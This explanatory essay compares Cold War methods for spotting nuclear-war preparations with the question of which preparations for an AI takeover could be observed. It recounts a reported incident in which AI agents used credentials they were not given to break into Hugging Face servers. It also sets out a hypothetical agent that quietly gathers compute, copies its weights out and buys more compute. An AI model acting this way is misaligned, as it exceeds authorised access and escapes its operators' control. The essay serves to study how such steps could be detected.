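# Physical preparations for nuclear war compared with observable precursors of AI takeover

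## What counts as a preparation and when it gives warning

Governments that fear a nuclear attack watch for preparations for one. Some researchers who fear that an AI might one day take control from humans have begun to ask whether its preparations would also be visible.

Trucks carrying nuclear warheads from a storage site to an air base need drivers and armed escorts, and they have to travel by road to a particular place. American analysts during the Cold War wanted to know about such movements. *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a secret 1959 CIA article by Patton, described lists of Soviet units where any activity would matter. One example was an air transport unit that analysts suspected did nothing but ferry nuclear "pills" to operational commands.

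The other scene took place on 10 July 2026, when an AI agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found login credentials exposed on the internet that it had not been given. They were for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, agents later used the credentials, along with further security flaws, to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system carrying out the entire intrusion. The agents were looking for ways to complete tasks, some of which had no known solution, and the incident was not an attempted takeover. But a takeover attempt might well include using someone else's credentials, which doesn't require a convoy or any other visible movement of equipment.

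This comparison is meant to show how much of what people learned from watching for nuclear preparations applies to AI, and in particular which of an AI's preparations for a takeover anybody could notice in time to stop it.

### Preparation, capability and intent

A preparation is a step that comes before an attack or a takeover and makes it possible or more likely to succeed. A capability is simply having the means. A state that keeps missiles in silos always has a capability, so its neighbours learn nothing new from the missiles being there on a given day. The line between the two is a matter of judgement. In *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972), Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for more than twenty years, gives the example of a programme to build large numbers of submarines. The submarines might be used in a war some day, but the programme comes so long before any attack that its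 value as a sign is doubtful.

Intent is harder to judge. An old military rule holds that intelligence officers should estimate what an enemy can do, not what he intends to do. Grabo thought the rule sound for a field commander but inadequate for a government, which expects to hear what is going to happen. She asked people who doubted that intent could be judged whether they would have said so as the German High Command in the spring of 1944, when Allied forces were gathering in Britain. She admitted that this was about the most conspicuous case in history, but argued more generally that states do not ordinarily pay for a great and sudden build-up of forces without expecting to use it, so the build-up is often the best single evidence of intent. This inference depends heavily on the build-up being expensive. A step that takes few resources reveals much less about the purpose behind it, and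 this is true of many steps on a computer.

A preparation also need not lead to an attack soon, or at all. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 and 21 August 1968 had moved to the border on 7 and 8 May and then waited for more than three months. A defector from one of these units said that his regiment received its ammunition on 9 May and then had to give it back. The United States did not attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in October 1962, because the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. Grabo argued that American intentions were still knowable, since an attack had been likely and the Soviet leaders withdrew because they could see that it was.

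### Indicators and indications

Organised watching for such steps began in the late 1940s. Grabo repeats a story, without vouching for it, that President Truman grew tired of contradictory reports during the Berlin blockade of 1948 and asked who was keeping track of "all these indications". Around then, American and British intelligence agencies began to list actions the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. By the spring of 1950 two small American groups were gravely worried by what they had collected, but their informal reports probably never reached policymakers. Within weeks of North Korea's attack on South Korea that June, several agencies were meeting weekly to review the evidence, and in January 1951 the group became the Watch Committee. From 1954 it had a permanent staff, the National Indications Center, which had 25 people when Patton described it.

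Analysts distinguish between indicators and indications. Patton defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviets had to take before they were ready for hostilities, and an indication as evidence that they were taking it or had taken it. Grabo loosened the definition of an indicator to cover steps that an enemy "should or may" take. Under both definitions, analysts name indicators in advance, such as a callup of reservists, and then look for indications of them. A report that new cards have gone out to reservists is a weak indication of a callup, since the cards may mean a mobilisation, routine refresher training or a change in paperwork.

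Patton's colleagues chose indicators by asking which steps were essential, which would mostly follow a decision to attack, and what information they would accept as evidence. They also asked how to tell precautions from preparations for a deliberate attack, since a frightened state and an aggressive one may both put their forces on alert. They then sorted the indicators into four stages, from long-range military programmes to actions immediately before an attack. By 1972 most lists had dropped the stages because real crises did not follow them. In 1968 steps expected in the last days before an attack came months early, and in 1956, when Soviet forces put down the Hungarian revolt, everything happened within days.

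### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice, before an attack begins, that one may be coming. Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, such as the detection of missiles in flight. Patton distinguished the two partly by how they were obtained. People deduced strategic warning from evidence about preparations, while tactical warning came largely from machines such as radar. The distinction is not always clear. Grabo wondered whether a warning in the early afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, would have been strategic or tactical.

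Officials have never settled on one definition of strategic warning, a lack that Grabo regretted. Intelligence officers used the term for a judgement that an attack was probable, whenever it might come. The military dictionary of the time defined it as a notification that hostilities might be imminent, anywhere from minutes to days or longer ahead. A 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, used nearly the same wording. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, points out that "imminent" there could cover both missiles already on their way and a judgement that an attack is days off. A 1979 directive for the intelligence agencies counted only strategic warning as warning. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found more recent definitions that put strategic warning at six months to two years, and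 others that distinguish it from tactical warning by the scale of the threat or the rank of the person who receives the message. An official told that there will be "strategic warning" could therefore expect two years' notice or ten minutes'.

The definitions agree more closely that a warning has to reach someone and convince them. American forces in Korea met Chinese troops in late October 1950, took prisoners and identified units. On 15 November a committee in Washington gave what Grabo considered a substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention. No one ordered the American forces to stop advancing, and the Chinese offensive began on 27 November. In Grabo's view the warning failed, regardless of what intelligence was on file.

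### What the same words mean for AI

In an AI takeover, an AI system, or several acting together, would gain decisive control over human affairs against human wishes. This has never happened. Loss of control is a broader condition, in which a system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse this. A company could lose control of a system that never came close to taking over. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, treats loss of control as a spectrum, with an agent that accumulates power at the catastrophic end.

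An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out many steps on its own. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model. Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, needed to train or run a model. A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to a computer system.

*Signals in the Noise* describes a hypothetical case in which an agent inside an AI laboratory obtains extra compute over several weeks by submitting requests that look legitimate. It uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to cloud servers outside the laboratory, and later pays for more compute from cryptocurrency accounts. These steps are preparations in the same sense as moving warheads, because each makes a later attempt more likely to succeed but is not itself the attempt. They take place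 on computers, but the chips they depend on sit in buildings and draw electricity.

### Five tests

Patton's questions and Grabo's experience of where the lists fell short suggest five tests that apply to both missile units and software.

Not seeing a preparation is reassuring only if an attacker can't skip it or do something else instead. Grabo thought that any attacking state must at a minimum supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and give the order. Most entries on an indicator list were things the state might do, and even a major crisis could involve only a small fraction of them.

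A preparation can give warning only if it leaves a trace, meaning a change that a person or an instrument could record. The trace can be an absence. Patton suggested that embassy staff in Moscow check whether fire engines were missing from their stations, which might help confirm that late civil defence measures were under way. Decisions leave far fewer traces than movements do. Grabo observed in *Warning Intelligence*, a short public account from 1987, that analysts can count tanks and aircraft but not political developments, and that an attacker needs to take few political steps.

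A trace is of little use unless it is distinctive, meaning that ordinary activity would seldom produce it. The day before North Korea attacked, the American military attaché in Seoul reported considerable movement north of the border but thought it might be for manoeuvres. Patton wanted analysts to treat every Soviet exercise as a possible rehearsal for an attack. This guards against surprise but makes false alarms more likely.

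The likelihood ratio measures how distinctive a trace is. It is the chance of seeing the trace when a preparation is under way, divided by the chance of seeing it when none is. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. If the odds of a preparation in a given month are 1 to 999, and the trace appears in 90 per cent of months with a preparation and 9 per cent of months without, the ratio is 10. Seeing the trace then raises the odds to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1 per cent. To make the odds even, the trace would have to be about a thousand times more likely during a preparation than at other times. A rare event therefore remains unlikely after a merely suspicious sign. Grabo knew of attempts to use the theorem in warning work and thought that much of the benefit came from making analysts weigh each item against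 several explanations.

A trace gives useful warning only if it leaves enough time to respond before the attack. The attaché's report from Seoul also fails this test, since it reached Washington some hours after the attack. Patton already saw the problem growing in 1959. Missiles were shortening the interval between decision and attack, there was less activity to observe beforehand, and his colleagues had not yet managed to write a satisfactory list of indicators for missile forces.

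Finally, someone must be in a position to see the preparation. Patton's office planned separate lists for different observers, including one for travellers looking out of train windows. Even people who see a preparation may not report it in enough detail. In July 1968 Western tourists in Poland saw Soviet troops moving and promptly told the American embassy, but analysts couldn't tell from their reports which were combat units and which were supply columns. Conversely, a clear sign may go unseen. Grabo wrote that if a front-line company received maps of the ground just across the border, any analyst would understand what it meant, but that an analyst might go a whole career without getting such a report in time.

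A step can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, an employee who is secretly looking for another job has to go to an interview, so she takes an afternoon off. The step is necessary, it leaves an entry in the leave records, it comes weeks before any resignation, and her manager sees it. But it is not distinctive, because a visit to the dentist leaves the same entry. A signed contract with the new firm would be distinctive, but her manager never sees that. If she interviews by video call during her lunch break, there is no entry in the leave records.

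## How nuclear forces are made ready and what outsiders can see

How much outsiders could see of a country's preparations for nuclear war depends mostly on where it keeps its warheads beforehand. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia's armed forces had about 4,400 warheads in March 2026. About 1,600 were already on long-range missiles in silos, on trucks or in submarines. Soldiers would have to take the other 2,800 out of storage, move them and attach them to missiles or aircraft before anyone could use them.

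These researchers at the Federation of American Scientists work from government statements, news reports and commercial satellite images. They are more confident in their numbers for long-range weapons than for short-range ones. Russia is the main example here because researchers have reconstructed its procedures in some detail.

### Short-range weapons

Nearly 1,800 of the stored warheads are for non-strategic weapons, a loose term for weapons not covered by the treaties on long-range forces. These weapons include torpedoes, bombs for fighter aircraft, and short-range missiles such as the Iskander. The 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence looks after every Russian warhead that isn't mounted on a weapon. In *Lock them Up*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Podvig and Serrat (2017) counted 12 national storage sites and 34 smaller ones that serve particular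 bases or regions.

Russia says that it keeps all its short-range warheads in central storage. In a crisis that might lead to war, which Russian planners call a "threatening period", the directorate would move them closer to the forces that would fire them. Podvig and Serrat describe two ways it could do this. It could take the warheads to a smaller store and hold them there, perhaps partly as a signal to the other side. In a more serious crisis, it could deliver them straight to combat units. Russia reportedly practised the first method in February 2013.

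The last steps differ by weapon, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), a research site that Podvig runs. When the order comes, the directorate's troops bring the warheads out of the bunker in their containers and load them on special trucks. Trucks carrying warheads for ground-launched missiles normally drive to a meeting point away from the missile base. There the troops unpack each warhead, fit it to a missile and load the missile on its launcher. Bombs go to a set area of the airfield, where the directorate's troops keep custody of them until loading them on an aircraft that is ready to take off. The troops can probably keep warheads in the field for days and maybe weeks, but must eventually return them to a proper store.

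Russia publishes no timetable for any of this. The distances suggest it would take hours where the store is close to the airfield. It would probably take longer in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, because the store there is more than 1,000 kilometres from the national site that supplies it.

Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing such a move because they know where to look. At the Soltsy air base, a rectangular security perimeter surrounds the nuclear store, while the store for ordinary weapons has nothing similar. Satellites can photograph trucks and trains at the gates, listening stations can pick up unusual radio traffic, and people living nearby may notice closed roads or extra guards. Podvig and Serrat judged that governments' own satellites and sensors would be adequate for detecting warhead movements. But a photograph of a closed truck doesn't show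 what is inside. A guarded train is also a rather weak warning sign by itself, because normal operations involve moving a very large number of weapons between stores, mostly by rail (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

The United States, by contrast, keeps its nuclear bombs in Europe in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, up to four to a vault, at air bases in several NATO countries. Small American units guard the bombs and would hand them over to the host country's air force only on the president's order. Crews could raise a bomb and load it onto an aircraft without a convoy and largely out of sight of satellites. The US Air Force has listed a smaller "intelligence signature" among the advantages of this arrangement. Incirlik in Turkey is an exception, because no American fighter wing was based there in 2017 and aircraft would have had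 to fly in first.

### Bombers

Russia has roughly 60 active long-range bombers, and in normal times none of them carries nuclear weapons. Podvig found no sign that Soviet or Russian bombers had ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. The bombers seem to have taken off with such weapons only for nuclear tests.

Kristensen and colleagues think about 200 weapons for these aircraft may be at two bomber bases, Engels on the Volga and Ukrainka in the far east, with the rest in central storage. The store at a base can be several kilometres from the runway, and the directorate keeps the warheads apart from the cruise missiles that would carry them. Its troops would have to drive the warheads to the missiles, attach them and take the armed missiles to the aircraft. Arming the bomber force could take hours or days.

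Russia prepares its bombers mostly outdoors, on large airfields that satellites photograph often. Unusual numbers of vehicles, fuel trucks and aircraft with engines running would be noticeable. But crews also load these bombers with non-nuclear cruise missiles to fire at Ukraine, so activity around a bomber isn't a distinctive sign of preparation for nuclear war.

Dispersal, which means moving weapons away from their usual bases so that they are harder to destroy, can also be a response to conventional attack. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Russian Tu-95 bombers at two air bases. Satellite images taken since then show most of the remaining Tu-95s at Ukrainka and the newer Tu-160s scattered over several airfields. An analyst who didn't know about the drone attack might have taken the scattering of the Tu-160s for a step towards nuclear war.

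### Road-mobile missiles

A large truck carries and launches each road-mobile missile. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a table accompanying the estimate by Kristensen and colleagues, lists 198 road-mobile intercontinental missiles and 126 in silos. The directorate's crews fit the warheads when a missile goes on duty and then hand the missile over to the Strategic Rocket Forces, so no warhead has to leave storage in a crisis. Outsiders would look for the launchers driving out of their garrisons.

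Mobile launchers would leave their garrisons to improve their chances of survival, because the enemy knows where the garrisons are but would have to find a launcher in a forest. Podvig cites an estimate in a Soviet document that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

A regiment of mobile launchers is hard to hide when it begins to disperse. The launchers are very large and travel with support vehicles. Some of these vehicles are parked outside under camouflage nets because their garrisons have no room for them. The launchers are much harder to find once they are under trees. Russia has given at least five mobile divisions a laser called Peresvet, officially for "covering up their maneuvering operations". Kristensen and colleagues suggest that one use may be to blind spy satellites.

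The time a regiment needs to leave is not public, but with crews on duty it should be hours at most. Regiments also leave regularly for training, so a departure is only weak evidence of preparation for war. A crew also doesn't have to leave to fire, since at least some Russian garrisons have garages with sliding roofs for launching from inside.

### Missile submarines

Russia has thirteen submarines that carry long-range nuclear missiles, with sixteen missiles each. The submarines are of two types, and at least one of each type is usually under repair. At the base, the directorate's crews put the warheads on a missile before the navy loads it into a submarine, and the warheads then travel with the submarine.

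Submarines are easy to count in port. If several left within a few days, satellites would probably show the empty piers, and other navies would notice that they had more submarines to follow. A state that expects war has good reason to send out extra submarines, because those in port are easy targets. They are much harder to find at sea, though they are sometimes spotted. Japan's navy saw one of the newer Russian submarines in the La Perouse Strait, north of Japan, in September 2025. Such a sighting shows where the submarine is but gives almost no indication of whether it is going to fire.

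A submarine already on patrol doesn't need to do anything visible before launching. Its crew has to receive a valid order and carry it out.

### Silos, where almost nothing has to move

The early Soviet intercontinental missiles were kept without their warheads, so the directorate's crews would have had to fetch the warheads from storage and fit them, much as they still would for an Iskander. In the second half of the 1960s the Soviet Union began putting missiles in silos, where crews installed the warheads and left them on. This removed one of the most useful steps for outsiders to watch, largely as Patton had foreseen.

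Russian missiles in silos and on submarines are now on alert, fitted with warheads, and can launch within minutes. The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos at a similar level of readiness.

Some preparation is still necessary, but it consists of sending messages. Podvig describes a Soviet procedure that he thinks Russia has kept in its essentials. In peacetime the launch system is physically unable to carry out a launch order. Before leaders can send the order, they have to send a preliminary command that opens the channels it travels through. Kristensen and colleagues report that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff are believed to have the briefcases for authorising a launch. An order from the president needs the signature of one of the other two.

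An eavesdropper might record a sudden burst of signals at this point, but to understand it he would have to decode the signals or have a source very close to those three people. He would then have minutes to convince his own government. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if it is fired from a submarine close to the coast. Satellites and radars would detect the launch, but they would provide only tactical warning.

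This is a large exception, because Russia's silos and submarines hold more than a thousand deployed warheads, though not all of those submarines are at sea at once. The forces that could do the most damage at the shortest notice therefore need the least visible preparation. The claim that nuclear attacks are observable in advance can apply only to attacks with weapons from storage, or to attacks by a state that chooses to get the rest of its forces ready first.

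### Why a planner might disperse anyway

A state planning to strike first has good reason to disperse its forces beforehand, because it has to expect the other side to strike back with whatever weapons survive. Bombers on airfields, mobile missiles in garrisons and submarines in port would be among the likely targets, and dispersing them gives the state something left to fight or threaten with. Its leaders would probably also want to move to shelters.

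The Soviet Union expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, which would give it time to raise the readiness of its forces. This is partly why it kept short-range warheads in storage and didn't fly bombers on nuclear patrols.

But an attacker that disperses its forces risks the victim seeing this and dispersing as well. A planner who cares most about surprise could leave everything where it is and launch from silos and submarines. So dispersal is likely before a deliberate attack, but it isn't necessary.

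Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would disperse its forces before 80 per cent of deliberate attacks, and that on an ordinary day there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing something that looks like dispersal. If watchers see none, the likelihood ratio is 20 per cent divided by 95 per cent, or about 0.2, so the odds of an attack fall to roughly a fifth of what they were. This is useful evidence, but it falls well short of ruling out an attack. If watchers do see dispersal, the ratio is 80 divided by 5, or 16, and odds of 1 to 999 become 16 to 999, a probability of about 1.6 per cent. In a crisis, dispersal would be even weaker evidence of a coming attack, because a frightened state would also disperse its forces to protect them.

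### Alert levels

Armed forces usually raise their readiness in stages. The American scale, DEFCON ("defence readiness condition"), runs from 5 in normal peacetime to 1 when nuclear war is imminent or under way. Different commands can be at different levels. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2 while most other American forces stayed at 3.

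A change of alert level begins as an order, and the physical changes that follow depend on the weapon. Commanders cancel leave and call crews back to base. Ground crews load bombers, and pilots wait near their aircraft or move them to other airfields. Submarines in port get ready to sail, and mobile command posts may take off. In 1962 the Strategic Air Command kept about an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board and spread many of its smaller bombers over other airfields, including civilian ones. Silo crews have much less to do because they are on duty around the clock at every alert level.

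American bombers have not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991, and getting them ready would now take more visible work than it did then.

Outsiders generally can't read the order itself and have to infer it from the activity that follows, which may not come. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces. According to Podvig, only one division obeyed, and all the others recognised the order as a mistake. An observer who intercepted the message would have believed that the whole force was going on alert, even though there was very little to see at the bases.

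### Nuclear or conventional?

Outsiders who see a launcher move may not know what it carries. The physicist James Acton (2020) calls this pre-launch ambiguity in *Is It a Nuke?*. Some weapons are dual-use, meaning the same missile or aircraft can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Others come in nuclear and conventional versions that look alike. Every Chinese, Russian and American aircraft with a nuclear role is dual-use, and so is nearly every Russian non-strategic weapon.

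Analysts can misjudge a weapon in three ways. They may not know whether that type of weapon has a nuclear role. They may confuse two similar versions of it. Or they may know that a launcher can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads but not which kind is on it, or even whether nuclear warheads are available nearby. NATO has this last problem with the Russian forces in Kaliningrad.

These mistakes go in both directions. In a false positive, analysts take a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, so an ordinary deployment looks like preparation for nuclear use. In a false negative, they take a nuclear weapon for a conventional one, as the CIA did with Soviet cruise missiles in Cuba in 1962. Acton thinks intelligence analysis is about equally likely to produce either error. But when analysts can't decide, political and military leaders may assume the weapon is nuclear, which makes false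 positives more likely.

What outsiders can learn depends a good deal on how a country organises its forces. China seems to keep its nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades at separate sites, so identifying a unit gives an observer some indication of which kind it has, at least until the unit leaves its garrison. Russia appears to separate few if any of its dual-use units, and the United States doesn't separate its dual-use aircraft by role.

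Acton argues that confusion before a launch could be more serious than confusion after one, which is the focus of most public debate. This is partly because it can last much longer and gives governments time to do things they could not do while a missile is in flight. For example, they might attack launchers they believe are conventional and unintentionally destroy nuclear missiles. He admits that the chance of such an escalation is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to estimate. He proposes modest steps to reduce it, such as having the three countries declare which of their missiles and aircraft are nuclear, conventional or dual-use, and privately discuss any differences that outsiders can see.

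Physical changes to equipment can also remove some ambiguity. When the United States took its B-1B bombers out of the nuclear role, technicians welded a metal sleeve into the fittings for cruise missile pylons and removed the connectors that nuclear weapons need. Satellites can't detect a missing connector, so this reassurance depends on letting inspectors examine the aircraft up close.

### What is left to observe with in 2026

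For most of the 2010s, Russian and American inspectors could examine each other's nuclear missiles up close. New START, a treaty that entered into force in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It allowed short-notice inspections in which inspectors could count the warhead-carrying vehicles on a missile, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* explains. The two countries also regularly notified each other of matters such as individual missiles going on or off duty and the locations of heavy bombers, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank.

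Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The United States then withheld its own data updates and its notifications on the status and location of its forces, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and there are now no inspections or notifications under it.

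A 1988 agreement obliges the United States and Russia to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles in advance. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to it. On the day New START ended, TASS published *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, in which the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko argued for continuing such exchanges. These notices help stop anyone from mistaking a test for an attack, but they don't cover warheads leaving storage or launchers leaving a garrison.

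Beyond that, mostly promises and talk remain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, but Washington turned down a formal arrangement to do so. The two countries agreed in February 2026 to restore a high-level link between their militaries that had been suspended since 2021. On 19 November the Chinese, Russian and American presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

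The inspections were never designed to detect sudden preparations, so their loss matters less for that purpose than one might expect. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) points out that past treaties monitored large objects such as missiles and bombers and are not adequate for monitoring warheads directly. Treaty monitoring did give analysts a detailed picture of normal activity, which they need to recognize unusual movements. Kristensen and colleagues expect confidence in outside estimates to decline without the data.

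Outsiders will probably still be able to see slow changes. Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by putting more warheads on its existing missiles and bombers. Loading the bombers would take hours or days, but fully loading the submarines could take months, and changing the warheads on the land-based missiles could take several years.

Commercial satellites now let private researchers follow much of this slower work, which in Patton's time was a job for secret agencies. In December 2025 the commander of Russia's rocket forces announced that the last new missile had gone into its silo at the Kozelsk missile field. Images from March 2026 showed two silos where construction had not even begun. At Asipovichy in Belarus, images have shown a former Soviet nuclear depot acquiring four layers of fencing, air defence positions and a railway line with a loading platform. Researchers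 have also used evidence from the ground, such as radiation indicators on nearby buildings and a railway tender that mentioned a site for giving out iodine. (Iodine tablets protect the thyroid after a release of radiation.)

Yet nobody outside government can say whether there are any warheads in the depot. President Lukashenko of Belarus claimed in December 2024 that his country had "dozens" of them, but as of March 2026 Kristensen and colleagues had found no conclusive public evidence either way. Satellites can photograph a railway because it takes years to build and stays in place, but a train could deliver the warheads between two photographs. Governments have better satellites and can also listen to communications, but they face a similar difficulty.

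States could make preparations slower and easier to see. Podvig and Serrat proposed that Russia and the United States move all short-range warheads in Europe to a few central stores and let inspectors visit the emptied ones. Inspectors would only have to confirm that these held nothing nuclear, so neither country would need to reveal how many warheads it had or open the stores it still used. A state could still load weapons onto an aircraft near a central store and fly them to almost any airfield, but it couldn't keep them there for long without equipment that inspectors would recognise. Neither government has adopted the idea.

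For each type of weapon, the table applies the five tests to the step outsiders are most likely to notice. The entries for silos and for submarines on patrol show why outsiders can't rule out an attack just because they see no preparations.

| Weapon and step | Necessary? | Leaves a trace? | Distinctive? | Early enough? | Who could see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons: warheads leave storage | Yes, but with no convoy if bombs are already under the aircraft | Yes: trucks, trains, guards, radio traffic | Partly; routine transport looks similar | Probably hours to days | Satellites, listening stations, local people |
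| Bombers: crews load nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes: vehicles and ground crews on an open airfield | Partly; crews load conventional missiles too | Hours or days | Satellites, if overhead at the right time |
| Road-mobile missiles: launchers leave garrison | No; some can fire from their garages | Yes: large vehicles in convoy | Weakly; regiments leave for training | Perhaps hours, or none if they stay | Satellites at the garrison, far less in forests |
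| Submarines: extra boats leave port | No; boats on patrol can already fire | Yes in port, very little at sea | Weakly; departures are routine | Perhaps days, or none for boats on patrol | Satellites over ports, other navies |
| Silo missiles: leaders send launch commands | Yes | Only signals | Only to someone who can read them | Minutes | Almost nobody outside the chain of command |

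## Nuclear preparations that were missed or misread

In 1962 the Soviet Union took 158 nuclear warheads out of storage and shipped them to Cuba. American intelligence searched for them but didn't locate any, although warheads leaving storage should be among the easier nuclear preparations to notice. Cuba is one of four cases that test how visible such preparations are in practice.

### Cuba, 1962

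The Soviet deployment to Cuba began at the end of July 1962. Ships with unusually large hatches carried medium-range missiles in their holds, mostly between mid-September and mid-October. The missiles could reach Washington from Cuba. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Misjudged Cuba Buildup, Memos Say* (1992), analysts that summer were so sure Moscow would not take such a risk that they discounted growing evidence to the contrary. They changed their minds after a U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October.

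The CIA's *Cuba 1962* (1964), a secret staff study, reviewed what American intelligence had found. Analysts had located six medium-range missile sites with 24 launch positions. They identified 33 missiles during the crisis but later counted 42 leaving, so they had missed nine. They also found three unfinished sites for longer-range missiles, which never arrived. They underestimated Soviet troops by a much wider margin, estimating about 22,000 when there were almost 43,000.

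The missiles were probably useless without nuclear warheads, and President Kennedy repeatedly pressed the CIA to find them. Analysts found vans that probably carried nose cones, and about two dozen suitable containers at an airfield in Mariel, but they couldn't see what was inside. They measured the missiles lying under canvas on their transporters, and none was long enough to have a nose cone attached. The bunkers at the medium-range sites were unfinished. More than a year later the CIA still couldn't say whether any warheads had reached Cuba, and it admitted that photography might have missed them.

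Soviet veterans and documents have since revealed how many nuclear warheads reached Cuba. The National Security Archive (2008), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, traced 90 warheads to the freighter Indigirka, which docked at Mariel on 4 October. Another 68 came on the Aleksandrovsk, which arrived just after Kennedy announced a blockade. Kristensen and Norris, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, give the same total of 158, nearly 100 of them for short-range weapons.

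| Weapon | Warheads sent | What American intelligence made of the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| R-12 medium-range missile | 36 | Found the launch sites and most of the missiles |
| R-14 longer-range missile | 24, which stayed on the ship | Found three unfinished launch sites |
| FKR cruise missile | 80 | Mistook it for a non-nuclear coastal defence missile |
| Luna short-range rocket | 12 | Saw launchers but discounted nuclear warheads |
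| Il-28 bomber | 6 | Saw the aircraft and later judged that they were for Cuba's own air force |

The R-12 warheads were in a bunker near Bejucal. On 16 October the CIA told Kennedy that Bejucal was the best candidate for a nuclear store. But the site had only one fence, and analysts expected guard posts and extra fencing around Soviet nuclear weapons. By 22 October they had turned their attention to another site, which had double fences. Low-flying aircraft photographed Bejucal on 23, 25 and 26 October, and the pictures showed vans of the type that carried warheads, but analysts paid little attention to them. Strong fences were not a reliable sign of nuclear weapons, because the Soviet forces had also put double fences around a port depot for nitric acid, which the missiles needed to burn their fuel.

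In *The War was Averted*, his memoir of commanding the Soviet nuclear arsenal in Cuba, Beloborodov describes how his men hid the warheads. They unloaded the ship Indigirka over three nights, while noisier work went on at other piers, and put the warheads in canvas-covered trucks with everyday supplies in view. The trucks travelled in convoys of up to 25 vehicles, which anyone beside the road could see, but the men had made them almost indistinguishable from the military traffic already on every road. They drove in daylight, because Cuban drivers with blinding headlights made the roads dangerous at night, and they did without the motorcycle escorts that accompanied missiles. Some warheads travelled more than 1,100 kilometres this way.

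American intelligence also missed the most important movement, the transfer of warheads from Bejucal to the R-12 sites around Sagua la Grande. The Soviet commander ordered it on 26 October, at the height of the crisis, and the warheads arrived at about noon the next day.

The best clue was the Aleksandrovsk, a ship that had loaded at an Arctic naval port where no merchant ship was known to have called before. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA linked it to nuclear weapons in January 1963, but the staff study a year later still allowed that the voyage might have had nothing to do with them. The Indigirka, carrying more than half of the warheads, had sailed from the same Arctic bay in September 1962, but the study assumed that every ship except the Aleksandrovsk had come through the Baltic, the Black Sea or the Panama Canal.

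Misjudging the short-range weapons could have been disastrous. The original Soviet plan, Malinovsky and Zakharov's *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* (1962), included 16 cruise missile launchers with five nuclear warheads each. American planners didn't know this when they prepared to invade. The National Security Archive (2012) published a Pentagon estimate of 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days, which assumed no nuclear explosions. Kristensen and Norris think that if the Americans had invaded, Soviet forces would most likely have used these weapons against the landing troops and the American base at Guantanamo.

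On 27 October 1962 Moscow forbade its commanders in Cuba to use their tactical nuclear weapons without an order, though the commanders had the physical means to do so. The National Security Archive (2013) later established from Soviet records that the last 98 warheads left Cuba on the freighter Arkhangelsk on 1 December. American intelligence did not know what the ship was carrying.

### Project RYaN and Able Archer, 1981 to 1984

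American analysts had dismissed a site in Cuba because it lacked one expected sign. Two decades later the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, went to the other extreme and collected signs of almost everything. Its Project RYaN, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, aimed to detect Western preparations for a surprise strike. In a secret 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told his officers not to miss a real risk of war.

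The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), a catalogue it shared with East German intelligence, covers politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. For each area it lists a few main tasks, then broad indicators for each task, and finally detailed ones, nearly 200 in all. For example, task 1 in the political area is to discover a decision to attack. Indicator 1.1 is an extraordinary meeting of the National Security Council, and indicator 1.1.6 is a large number of official cars parked at the White House, which an officer could count even without learning what the Council was discussing.

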